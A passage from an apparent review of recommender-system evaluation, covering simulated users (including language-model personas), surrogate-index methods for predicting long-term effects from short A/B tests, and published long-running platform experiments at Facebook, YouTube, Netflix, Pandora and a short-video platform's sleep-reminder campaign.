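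No recommender did best on every measure. iALS became the most accurate on the larger film dataset and on Epinions, but almost never recommended the least popular items. Two neural networks, Mult-VAE and NeuMF, recommended the widest range of items, though NeuMF's accuracy was mediocre at best. On Epinions, RP3β first recommended many obscure items and then moved towards popular ones, so a test of only the first round would have overstated how many obscure items it recommended in the long run.

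On the larger film dataset, the corrections reduced popularity bias for all 50 rounds, but only at high strengths (0.6 or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1). On Epinions, which has less data per item, they often had little effect. Combining Mult-VAE with xQuAD gave the fairest results on both datasets.

The random choice rule probably makes the corrections look more effective than they would be with real users, who mostly look at the top of a list. If users are as likely to pick the thirtieth item as the first, moving an obscure song into place 25 helps the musician as much as moving it to the top. The accuracy scores also get harder to interpret as the simulation runs. Epinions users start with about 35 ratings each and gain 50 more, and the researchers draw their test data from all of these ratings. By the end, a recommender's accuracy depends partly on how well it predicts random picks from its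 own earlier lists.

### Testing predictions on people

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) took the choice rule for their simulation from one experiment and then checked the simulation's predictions in a second.

In their model, readers and news articles each have a position on a five-point scale from far left to far right. A reader sees ten articles about the same event, clicks on one, and may then like or share it. The chance of clicking on an article is proportional to

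β^(10 − rank) × preference,

where rank is the article's place in the list and preference is how strongly readers with that political position favour articles with that article's position.

The ranking orders articles by popularity points. A click earns 1 point, and a like or share adds η more. Left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each have their own ranking, which multiplies points from the other groups by 1 − λ. Everyone therefore sees the same list when λ is 0, while each group's ranking counts only its own readers' points when λ is 1.

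For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 432 people in the US and showed them articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made it 1.09 times as likely to be clicked, so the top article was about 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the tenth. Centrists chose centrist articles twice as often as expected by chance, and people at the extremes chose articles matching their own position about one and a half times as often. About half the people at either extreme said they would like or share what they had read, compared with 30–40% of the others.

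With these values, simulated readers moved towards more extreme articles as either personalization (λ) or the reward for likes (η) increased. This is because people at the extremes give more likes. If likes earn many points, the articles these people prefer rise in the list, and more moderate readers on the same side then click on them too. Personalization had a stronger effect than the reward for likes.

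The second experiment, with 1,534 people, used rankings that changed as participants clicked. It compared the neutral setting (λ = 0, η = 0) with full personalization and a very large reward for likes (λ = 1, η = 100), where a click followed by a like counts as much as 101 ordinary clicks. There were 24 separate rankings, each with about 253 readers. With personalization and the large reward, left-wing and right-wing participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often and on centrist articles 15–20% less often. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. Across the eight combinations of topic and setting, the correlation between simulated and measured levels was 0.88 for both extremism and polarization (the gap between what the two sides read).

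This is much better evidence than a simulation alone, but there are only eight points, and a high correlation does not show that the predicted sizes are right. The result shows that the model can predict what happens when a list starts to respond to its readers. Both experiments used the same website and the same four topics, however, so they don't show whether the model would work on another platform. The experiment changed λ and η together, so it can't confirm that personalization matters more. Participants also had to click on a political article, whereas someone on a real feed can read about football or close the app.

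Each participant saw a topic only once, so the rankings had time to change but people's political attitudes did not. Field experiments would be needed to test whether months of such reading would alter those attitudes.

### Language models as simulated users

In newer simulators, a language model plays each user. Researchers give it a persona, a short description of a person's tastes and habits, and the model simulates what that person would click on and when they would leave. This saves researchers from writing a rule for every situation. However, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* that it is hard to determine why such a user made a particular choice.

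Companies have begun to compare these simulators with real experiments. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) describe ContextSim, which also invents a daily schedule for each user, so that the same person may browse differently at lunch and late at night. They tested it on 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation platform, giving the simulated users only information from before each test. Its estimates of page visits matched the real order of results more closely than those of the other simulators tested. They then used it to choose settings for a live recommender. Visits rose from 3.21 pages to 4.15, compared with 3.26 for settings chosen by a standard accuracy score. These results are useful to a company, but they concern only short-term engagement.

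Page counts are also risky to simulate. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* that simulated users told to be very active keep browsing through films that don't suit them and then report high satisfaction. In one simulator, active users gave an average score of 6.51 when only one film in ten was a good match, while inactive users gave 3.18 when half the films were. Among real users of the film site MovieLens, by contrast, more active people give lower ratings on average.

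Kim and colleagues say this makes the evaluation invalid. But within each group, scores still fell as the recommendations got worse, from 7.44 to 6.51 among active users and from 3.18 to 3.06 among inactive ones. A company that tested two designs on the same simulated users would probably still rank them correctly, though the difference among inactive users is small enough to miss. The researchers tell the model how well each page matches the user's past tastes and make the simulated user leave after two poor pages in a row. This reduces the problem by restoring some of the handwritten rules that language models were meant to replace.

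Simulations of whole societies are validated less rigorously. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate interacting people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective validation, such as asking judges whether the behaviour seemed believable. Nearly all used a general-purpose model without fitting it to data about the people it was supposed to represent, and most drew conclusions from a single run. Studies of social media often checked whether the simulated posts read like real ones, but this is weak evidence that a simulation can predict how people react to a change in ranking.

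Simulated populations also tend to be too uniform. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most of the studies that measured variation found less of it in simulated populations than in human ones. This is a serious problem for research on niche tastes or political extremes, because the simulation may leave out the users who hold them.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested how much small changes in setup affect a simulation's results. In a game where two players can cooperate or cheat, rewriting the same persona as a bullet list instead of a paragraph reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, but a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a difference of only about 1 point. In a simulated social network of 100 users, showing ten posts instead of five increased the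 share of interactions between people with the same opinion from 54.2% to 56.8%, while changing how much users remembered made no significant difference. Feed size is a real design choice, so its effect is not in itself a flaw in the simulation, but a researcher who picked one size arbitrarily might attribute the result to something else.

Ye and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that every method is sensitive to its settings, and they reply that other fields have developed standard checks for this reason. Another is the cost of such checks, and they reply that a study meant only to suggest ideas needs fewer of them than one meant to guide policy. The hardest objection is that language models are not people, so a stable result may still be wrong. Ye and colleagues accept that such results may remain weaker than evidence from human participants, but note that researchers already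 use these simulations to test platform policies.

### Agreement between simulators

A company choosing between two designs may not need to know the exact size of an effect, as long as the simulator ranks the better design first. Tests by Kim and colleagues offer some support for this. They gave film lists to two simulators, and satisfaction dropped in both as the share of well-matched films fell from half to a tenth. Both simulators therefore ranked the lists in the same order, but the drop among inactive users was 0.12 points in one and 0.96 in the other. However, the researchers deliberately made the lists very unequal, and two designs that a company is seriously considering will usually be closer in quality.

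*UserArena* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same pair of recommendation designs in simulation and in an A/B test with real customers on a large Asian shopping platform. Of the simulators evaluated, the paper's own came closest to the real effect. A single pair of designs provides little evidence that a simulator can rank designs correctly, since a guess has an even chance of picking the better one.

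When researchers compare more designs, they can check whether the ranking depends on the simulator. *UserSimCRS v2* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) describes a toolkit that allows this by having different kinds of simulated user talk to the same film recommenders. Bernard and Balog see simulation as a way to shortlist the best systems before testing them on people, and a shortlist requires only a roughly correct ranking.

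In two simulations of the older kind, BPR was among the recommenders that pushed users most strongly towards popular products. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated users often choose for themselves and favour popular items, while Holzleitner and colleagues' pick at random from whatever they are shown. Because the result held under such different choice rules, the recommender is more likely to be the cause. But the effect was strong on Amazon and Epinions and much weaker on Last.fm, so a company would still need to run the test on its own data.

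None of these comparisons with real behaviour covers months or years. A simulator that predicts one visit well can still predict a hundred visits poorly, because each simulated choice becomes input for the next.

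## Predicting long-term effects from short company tests

Platforms with millions of users usually test a new ranking on real people for only days or weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), written after a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, summarises what companies know about predicting long-term effects from such tests. Its standard problem is to use seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later.

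Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical test lasts three days to three months, depending on how often people use the service. At least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for three months or more. During tests this long, engineers have to maintain the old version alongside the new one, the comparison group may miss out on an improvement, and other teams can't use those people for their own tests. Most companies therefore measure short-term effects and use them to predict long-term ones.

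### How a surrogate index works

A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-term outcome, computed from one or more proxy metrics. Medical researchers have long used single surrogates, such as tumour size in place of survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, showed how to combine several proxies using two sets of data. The first is the test itself, which records who had the new version and what they did in the first week. The second is a record of past users that covers both their behaviour in one week and their use of the service six months later. An analyst then takes three steps:

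1. Using the past data, fit a model that predicts use after six months from a week's behaviour and from background facts, such as how long someone has had an account.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the test, which gives each person a predicted level of use.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the comparison group from the average in the group with the new version.

If the model is linear, the result is

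predicted long-term effect = b₁ × effect on proxy 1 + b₂ × effect on proxy 2 + …

where each b is a coefficient from the regression on past data. If a 1% rise in weekly sessions went with a 0.6% rise in later use, a test that lifts sessions by 2% gives a prediction of +1.2%.

Random assignment makes the two groups in the test comparable, but the method needs two further assumptions. The first, surrogacy, is that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the proxies. Two people with the same background and the same first week should then have the same expected use six months later, whichever version they had. The second, comparability, is that the relation between the proxies and the later outcome is the same in the test as in the past data. Athey and colleagues prove that an analyst can't check these assumptions with the two datasets alone, because neither records both the version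 a person had and their long-term outcome.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, for which they had nine years of results. In one county, Riverside, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and used data from three other places to estimate how early outcomes relate to later ones. The estimate from an index based on the first 18 months was close to the nine-year effect, and its standard error was 35% smaller than direct measurement gave.

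Unlike a training course, a new ranking stays in place. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that earlier surrogate methods dealt with the long-term effects of short treatments. A permanent change keeps affecting people after the test, in ways that their first week may not reflect. This violates the usual surrogacy assumption, so Sigerson and colleagues list permanent changes as an open problem.

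### What happens when an assumption fails

Suppose the change that raises sessions by 2% works by showing more clickbait. Some users gradually lose interest in the feed, which reduces long-term use by 2% but does not affect the number of sessions during the test. The index still predicts a gain of 1.2%, but the true effect is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8%. The table compares this case with one in which the old relation between sessions and later use has weakened.

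| | Effect on sessions | True coefficient | Effect by other routes | Predicted effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | +2% | 0.6 | 0 | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| Surrogacy fails | +2% | 0.6 | −2% | +1.2% | −0.8% |
| Comparability fails | +2% | 0.2 | 0 | +1.2% | +0.4% |

The error from an outdated coefficient grows with the change in the proxy. Here it is (0.6 − 0.2) × 2% = 0.8 percentage points, and it would be half that if sessions rose by only 1%. The error from a missed route does not shrink when the proxy moves less. The same holds in the more general formulas that Athey and colleagues derive, so missed routes are the greater risk in a test that barely moves the proxies.

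Adding proxies can improve the prediction. If the company also surveyed users, it might find that satisfaction had fallen by 4%. If past data linked each 1% of satisfaction to 0.5% of later use, the index would give 1.2 − 2 = −0.8%, which is correct. But if the survey picked up only half of the loss in quality, the index would give +0.2%, and the company would still launch a harmful change. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser who learns from informative adverts that clicks predict purchases, then assumes the same is true of clickbait. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a proxy would probably reduce the error.

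A limit on the missed effect also limits the error. If the company is confident that other routes reduce long-term use by no more than 1%, the change in the example is still worth launching. Athey and colleagues show that without any such limit, the data are compatible with any long-term effect when the outcome has no upper or lower bound.

A surrogate index can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. It replaces each person's actual later use with a prediction, and predictions vary less from person to person. If the proxies explain 10% of the variation in later use, the confidence interval is about a third as wide as with direct measurement (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). The added precision is real if the assumptions hold, but, as the workshop participants noted, the interval does not account for the chance that they fail.

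Even a perfect index covers only the people in the test. Someone who opens an app once a month has a good chance of missing a seven-day test, so the results come disproportionately from heavy users, who may react differently from occasional ones.

### Two-week and two-month decisions at Netflix

The largest published check of the method's decisions comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied 1,098 versions of the service from 200 tests of personalization algorithms. They compared each version's measured effect on a daily outcome, averaged over 63 days, with the effect predicted from the first 14 days. Their index was an "auto-surrogate", meaning its proxies were the daily values of the outcome itself over those 14 days.

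On average, the predicted and measured effects were the same. If Netflix had launched every version with a significantly positive effect, the 14-day index and the 63-day measurement would have led to the same decision about 95% of the time. Of the versions with a significantly positive effect on the index, 79% also had one at 63 days (the index's precision). The index identified 65% of all the versions with a significantly positive effect at 63 days (its recall). No version with a significantly positive effect on the index was significantly harmful at 63 days.

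The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions were not worth launching. The following round numbers for 1,000 versions match all three percentages:

| | Launch at 63 days | Don't launch at 63 days |
|---|---|---|
| Index favours launch | 65 | 17 |
| Index does not favour launch | 35 | 883 |

The decisions agree for 948 of the 1,000 versions. Precision and recall show the index's usefulness better than this agreement rate does, because a company that never launched anything would still agree with the 63-day decision for 900 versions.

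The two measurements also cover the same people, and the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so a chance difference in those days affects both results. And 63 days is only about a third of the six months in the standard problem.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the faster tests are still worthwhile. With a recall of 65%, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to achieve the same total gain, but shortening tests from two months to two weeks could let it run up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests cost little and that the additional ideas are as good as the existing ones.

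The simplest auto-surrogate is the short-term effect on the metric that the company wants to predict, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. Most workshop participants found it hard to outperform. They mainly judged it by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term result, which is an easier test than predicting the size of the effect. They also valued simplicity, because managers want to know why an index has moved and tend to distrust one that nobody can explain.

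Sigerson and colleagues list situations where this simple measure does badly. A one-week test has no obvious equivalent of "active at least once a month". Travel bookings are too rare to count over a few days, so a company needs earlier signs of interest. Short-term revenue can mislead when a company earns it at the expense of engagement. A new product may also have no comparable history.

A more elaborate index can do better in such cases. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a company that wanted to increase revenue over 18 months by choosing which customers to target. From the first month on, effects estimated with a surrogate index were statistically indistinguishable from the effects on actual 18-month revenue. When the researchers instead chose customers by the effect on revenue in the first one to six months, the results were not detectably better than those of the company's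 existing policy.

### Good decisions and accurate estimates

An index can lead to the right decisions even if its estimates are wrong. If it always predicts twice the true effect, a company that launches every change with a positive prediction will make the right choice each time but expect twice the growth it gets. The company may also keep a feature whose benefits don't cover its running costs. Conversely, estimates that are correct on average can vary so much from test to test that the company often launches the wrong version.

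*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Netflix, proposes judging a rule for launching changes by the total gain it would have produced across past tests. Adding up the measured gains of the winning versions would overstate this total, because some versions win by luck. For example, a company that tests two identical versions and always picks the higher-scoring one will seem to gain something every time. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and running more tests of the same size doesn't remove it.

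Chou and colleagues avoid this problem by randomly splitting the users in each test. They apply the rule to one part to choose a winner, then measure the winner's effect in the other part. Using 123 past tests, they estimated that a new rule would increase the total gain in Netflix's main business measure by 33%, and Netflix adopted it. This is good evidence for choosing one rule over another, but only for outcomes the company could measure in past tests. If those tests lasted only a few weeks, the chosen rule is only known to be best for effects over a few weeks.

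### Learning from past users or past tests

The coefficients in a surrogate index often come from past users' records, and workshop participants expected such coefficients to be biased. People with a lot of free time tend to open an app often and to still be using it six months later. Persuading a busy person to open it more often won't give them more free time, so it may raise their later use by less than the coefficient implies. If half of the 0.6 in the earlier example reflects such differences between people, the effect of extra sessions is only 0.3, and the predicted gain should be 0.6% instead of 1.2%.

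Adjusting for known characteristics may not solve this. Sigerson and colleagues cite *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora. There, several methods based on ordinary user records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects of advertising, and sometimes got the sign wrong. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the surrogate index for cases with unmeasured factors such as free time.

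Participants preferred to learn the relation from past experiments, by checking whether changes that increased a proxy also increased the long-term outcome. This requires at least as many long tests as there are proxies in the index, and usually many more. Few companies have that many, and the ones they have are unrepresentative, because teams tend to end tests early when the effects are very large and keep long-term comparison groups mainly for important launches. Tests of clearly bad changes are especially likely to end early, so companies have less evidence about how well an index predicts harm.

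#### Errors that two metrics share

Past tests have another problem, called correlated measurement error. Suppose a change has no effect, but the group that receives it happens to include more enthusiastic users. That group will click more and stay longer, so the change seems to improve both metrics. Over many tests, these chance differences make clicks look like a good proxy for staying, even if no change ever affected either. Analysts can see this by randomly reshuffling users between the groups in old tests, which removes the real effects but leaves the measured effects on the two metrics strongly related.

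One remedy is to split the users in each test at random and measure the effect on clicks in one half and on staying in the other, so that chance differences in the two halves are unrelated. Another remedy is to estimate how much of the relation comes from shared error and subtract it. Netflix, Google and Booking.com have developed methods for this, but *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026), by a researcher at the online retailer Zalando, shows that subtraction can make it harder to pick the best proxy.

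His example has two candidates:

| | Relation due to real effects | Relation due to shared error | Observed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Proxy B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

A is the better proxy, and it leads by 0.8 before the correction. Subtracting the shared error gives the correct values but reduces A's lead to 0.2. The uncertainty from having a limited number of tests stays the same. To rank the two as reliably as it could without the correction, the company would have to cut that uncertainty to a quarter. This would take 16 times as many tests, because each halving takes four times as many.

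This only happens if metrics that go together across customers also tend to respond together when the company changes something. Provenzano found this pattern in 262 tests with 69 candidate proxies. The rank correlation between shared error and an error-free measure of proxy quality, obtained by splitting the customers, was 0.65. In simulations based on these tests, the uncorrected method put two proxies in the right order 82% of the time, compared with 64% for the worst correction. The methods ranked in much the same order on the real tests, but no individual correction differed from the uncorrected method by a statistically significant amount.

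The outcome in these tests was profit up to four weeks after each test, and about 90% of the variation in the measured effects on profit was noise. Subtracting the error may help when the outcome is less noisy or the company has many more tests. It is also the right approach if proxies are misleading in the way clicks are with clickbait, where people who click more also buy more, but changes that increase clicks reduce purchases.

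#### Teams that aim at the proxy

A short-term metric that predicted a long-term outcome in past tests can stop predicting it once teams try to raise that metric. One workshop participant described a company that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. A team could then raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days. But people who respond to a notification differ from those who used to come back on their own, so day-7 engagement would no longer predict day-60 engagement in the same way.

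Participants also warned against applying an index from one kind of change to another, such as from notifications to ranking. They agreed that a company needs to run some long tests to validate an index, although even a few are very useful. A company that keeps using an index should therefore repeat such tests from time to time.

### Blending proxies with the main measure

Sometimes a company can observe its main measure of success during a test, but not precisely enough to base a decision on it. In *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026), Winston Chou of Netflix, who also led the work on launch rules, proposes a weighted average:

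blended effect = a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the main measure

The best value of a is the one that would bring the largest expected gain in the main measure, given how the two effects were related in past tests. This value also depends on the size of the new test. In a small test, chance differences drown out the effect on the main measure, so the proxy should get most of the weight. In larger tests, the main measure should get more of it. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) had already shown that the quality of a proxy depends on the size of the test.

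Chou applied this to 15 Netflix tests with 50 versions, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the main measure. Clicks changed significantly in about 60% of versions and plays in 25%. With fewer than about 2 million people per version, the best blend was all clicks. At the median size of 5 million, it was 52% clicks and 48% plays, and at 25 million it was about 90% plays. He estimated that the blend would bring larger gains than either measure alone.

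Relying only on a proxy can become riskier as tests grow. If a change slightly increases clicks but has no effect on plays, a small test will usually miss the increase. In a very large test, the increase becomes statistically significant and the company launches a useless change. In Chou's simulations, the proxy-only rule led to more of these launches as tests got larger, unless the proxy matched the main measure perfectly. Blending makes effects on plays easier to detect, but plays are also a short-term measure, so Netflix would still need other evidence that more plays now mean more subscribers next year.

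### Scoring a proxy's reliability

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a single score for how far a company can trust a proxy:

score = 0.6 × correlation + 0.2 × sign agreement + 0.2 × (1 − fragility)

The correlation is between effects on the proxy and effects on the long-term outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Sign agreement is the share of tests in which both effects point the same way. Fragility is the share of user groups in which the effect on the proxy is opposite in sign to the overall long-term effect. For example, longer viewing time might be a good sign among new users but an early sign of fatigue among heavy users.

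Amudala tested the score on 80 simulated A/B tests built from public data on advertising and short videos. The best proxies scored 0.80 for advertising, with 13% fragility, and 0.62 for videos, with 68% fragility. Launch decisions based on these proxies matched those based on the long-term outcome in about 98% of cases.

This result is a weak test of the score, because the long-term outcome favoured launching all 50 advertising changes and 29 of the 30 video changes. A company that launched everything would have done equally well. Ranking the proxies by correlation alone also led to the same choice. The fragility measure can also penalise an accurate proxy. If a change benefits most people but harms heavy users, a proxy that correctly falls among heavy users counts as fragile. Checking groups separately is still sensible, but the proxy's change in each group should be compared with the long-term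 effect in that group.

### Pooling many past experiments

A company with a large archive of long tests can predict the long-term effect directly. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses past tests at the delivery company DoorDash to learn how effects in the first 20 days relate to the effect on day 55. For each new test, the method finds the past tests with the most similar early effects and fits the prediction to those. It needs only each test's daily average effects, which are much quicker to process than records of individual users.

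An ordinary surrogate index assumes that an effect develops over time in the same way as the behaviour it changes. If people who order more this week usually order only slightly more two months later, the index predicts that an effect on orders will fade too. But the effect can grow if users need time to discover an improvement. In 196 DoorDash tests, Hartog and colleagues found that effects and ordinary behaviour followed significantly different patterns over time (p = 0.00002), which is evidence that surrogacy, comparability or both fail there.

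For about 77% of roughly 1,000 metrics, the 50 most similar results followed a significantly different pattern from the rest, compared with about 5% expected by chance. This is a reason to use only similar tests. However, the comparisons draw on the same archive, so they are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence.

The new method works without the surrogacy assumption but requires past tests that resemble the new test. Each test counts as a single observation, so a company with only a dozen long tests can't use each of 20 days' effects as a separate predictor. The archive of past tests may also leave out very bad changes that teams stopped early. The researchers had no data on individual users, so they could compare their method only with simplified versions of the surrogate index.

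### Company outcomes and effects on society

Nearly all of these studies predict something the company wants for itself, such as daily use, plays, revenue or profit. Workshop participants agreed that platforms prioritize long-term business outcomes. An index that correctly predicts a 1.2% rise in use can't show whether the extra use makes people happier or more hostile to their political opponents. Users may stay because they are satisfied, because their friends stay, or because they have formed a habit.

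In principle, researchers could build a surrogate index for affective polarization. They would need data linking people's behaviour on a feed to how they feel about each political side years later, and a platform's activity logs don't contain those feelings. The surrogacy assumption would also be hard to defend, since a feed can affect people through conversations and news coverage that don't show up in click data. Interference would also distort the comparison, because a change in public debate reaches the comparison group too.

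Some evidence on social outcomes comes from outside the technology industry. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared surrogate estimates with the measured long-term results of nine randomized trials in development economics. The estimates tended to be too low with every version of the method. This was detectable only because researchers had followed the participants long enough to measure the real effects.

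## Company experiments that lasted months or years

The most direct way to find a long-term effect is to keep a test running until the effect appears. Companies do this by extending an A/B test or by keeping a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on the old version for months or years. They publish few of the results, so much of what outsiders know comes from blog posts, books and leaked Facebook documents. After a workshop with people from seven large platforms, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected several of these results in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Sigerson and colleagues later added others.

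| Company and change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook: send only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | After a year, time spent was higher than in the comparison group |
| Facebook: remove some quality terms from the ranking | After one month, impressions were up about 0.4% | After two years, overall activity was lower |
| YouTube: rank "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a holdout |
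| Pinterest: add badges | The number of daily users rose by 7% | In a test of over a year, the gain shrank to 2.5% |
| Pandora: change the number of adverts | Measured after two months | After a year, the effects could be more than twice as large |

### Notifications, quality and badges

In 2022, Meta reported that users in Facebook's notification test became more satisfied as well as more active. The effect was probably delayed because people who receive many irrelevant alerts learn to ignore all of them, and need time to notice that the remaining ones are worth opening.

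A quality term is a part of the ranking score that depends on the post itself and not on who is looking at it, such as a penalty for probable clickbait. In the Facebook test, removing the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show adverts, had the largest effect. The one-month result comes from a 2019 internal document, and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the later fall in activity, so it is unclear whether it outweighed the early gain. For YouTube, too, only the early loss has a figure. That result comes from YouTube's Cristos Goodrow, whom the investor John Doerr quotes in a 2017 book. Both companies seem to have gained from showing better material, and so did publishers who did not rely on clickbait.

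Microsoft once deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, worse. At first, users typed more queries to finish the same task, which a company could easily mistake for greater interest. They gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

Badges are the small marks on an app's icon that signal something new. Pinterest reported in 2015 that their effect on its number of daily users was still positive but had shrunk by almost two-thirds from the early result.

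YouTube spent more than four months testing a home page with more varied recommendations. The number of people who watched at least one video a day rose, and the increase grew over time. Twitter began keeping some users on a chronological feed in 2016. A 2022 paper reported that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users, and that about 8% more of what they saw was "marginally abusive". Twitter's ranked feed used quality measures as well as predicted engagement, so the test does not show that ranking by engagement alone reduces abuse.

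Satisfaction and well-being have been harder to change than activity. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". In one test, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and users kept on the old one for six months.

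### How many adverts to show

Showing more adverts raises revenue immediately, but users may respond by clicking less or leaving. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured one such response, "ads blindness", in which people learn to ignore adverts. How much they did so depended on the quality of the adverts they had already seen or clicked, including the pages the adverts led to. Good adverts taught people to pay more attention to adverts. The learned effect grew quickly at first and then levelled off, though on mobile phones it was still growing after many weeks.

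Google used these results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures, and halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages. This benefited users and probably advertisers with relevant adverts. Google gave up some short-term income for the sake of users' attention later. A company that shows 10% fewer adverts needs to earn about 11% more from each one to break even.

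Goli, Huang and colleagues described a 21-month Pandora experiment in which people who heard more adverts listened less, and some switched to a paid subscription. Subscriptions from the most annoyed listeners offset part of Pandora's loss. A two-month test, long by industry standards, could have missed more than half of the eventual effect.

People may use a service less without valuing it less. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis and his colleagues used a nine-year Facebook experiment in which a holdout group saw no adverts. They asked people with and without adverts how much money they would want in return for giving up Facebook, and found no significant difference between the groups. Users may dislike adverts only slightly, or the useful ones may make up for the rest.

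### How often the direction changes

Sigerson and colleagues report that most of the practitioners at the workshop did not consider changes of sign a common problem, and thought such cases were over-represented in public because they are more interesting. Microsoft researchers wrote in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction had become significant in the other. Netflix also found no significant gain that became a significant loss when it checked its two-week predictions.

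A simple model explains why changes of sign are uncommon. Suppose that a change has an immediate effect and that users also learn from it, with the learned part levelling off as it did at Google:

effect after t days = immediate effect + learned effect × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Here h is the half-life, the time it takes for half of the learned effect to appear. Workshop participants put the half-life for effects of ranking changes on daily users at around a month. Suppose that showing less clickbait immediately reduces use by 0.8%, but that people eventually use the service 1.2% more because they come to expect better posts. With a half-life of 30 days, the total effect is:

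| Day 7 | Day 21 | Day 48 | Day 90 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.62% | −0.34% | 0% | +0.25% | +0.40% |

The total effect differs in sign from the immediate effect only if the learned effect works in the opposite direction and is larger. For example, a learned gain of 0.6% would only reduce an immediate loss of 0.8% to 0.2%. Pinterest's badges produced an immediate gain, which a smaller learned loss reduced. At Pandora, the learned effect had the same sign as the immediate effect, so the total effect was larger.

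Participants named three areas where an effect is more likely to change sign over time. One is content quality, because people click on a misleading headline at once but take weeks to lose trust in a feed. Another is aggressive selling in games, which raises income until players leave. The third is pricing on sites such as Airbnb, where a night in a flat may be on sale for months and a short test covers only part of that time. If a host raises the price of nights far in the future, bookings may fall during the test, but the host can still sell those nights later. A company that can run only a few long tests should probably use them in these areas, even if such changes are rare overall.

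The published record is a poor basis for estimating how rare such reversals are. Companies tend to stop tests that begin badly, so they miss losses that would have turned into gains. Facebook could easily have stopped its notification filter test before the gain appeared. When a test begins well, the company often launches the change for everyone and loses the comparison group, so it can't detect a gain that later turns into a loss. Microsoft's criterion was also strict, since it required a significant effect in both directions. The practitioners have seen far more experiments than outsiders have, but most of those experiments were too short to show a reversal like the one in Facebook's quality test. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence is scarce.

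### Reminders to sleep

A temporary change can have a lasting effect if the recommender learns from how people respond to it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a bonus to these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so each person got at most one promoted reminder. The average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

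The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, versus 2.3% of the second. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher and total use 2.18% higher in the group with the bonus.

These averages include the large majority who never got a reminder. If the whole difference comes from the additional 16.2% who did, their late-night use rose by about 93%. That figure is relative to an average that includes the roughly one-third of the sample who never open the app at night. Relative to the average for night-time users, the rise is closer to 60%. The reminder was a single video of under 30 seconds that told people to go to bed, so even 60% is a surprisingly large response.

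Luo and colleagues then followed the same users for eight more weeks. They calculated these effects from weekly totals, so the figures for the campaign week differ slightly from those above:

| | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No significant difference |

The evidence of an effect is strong in every week for late-night use but weaker for total use, where the effect was significant only at the 10% level in weeks 1, 2 and 6.

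#### The proposed mechanism

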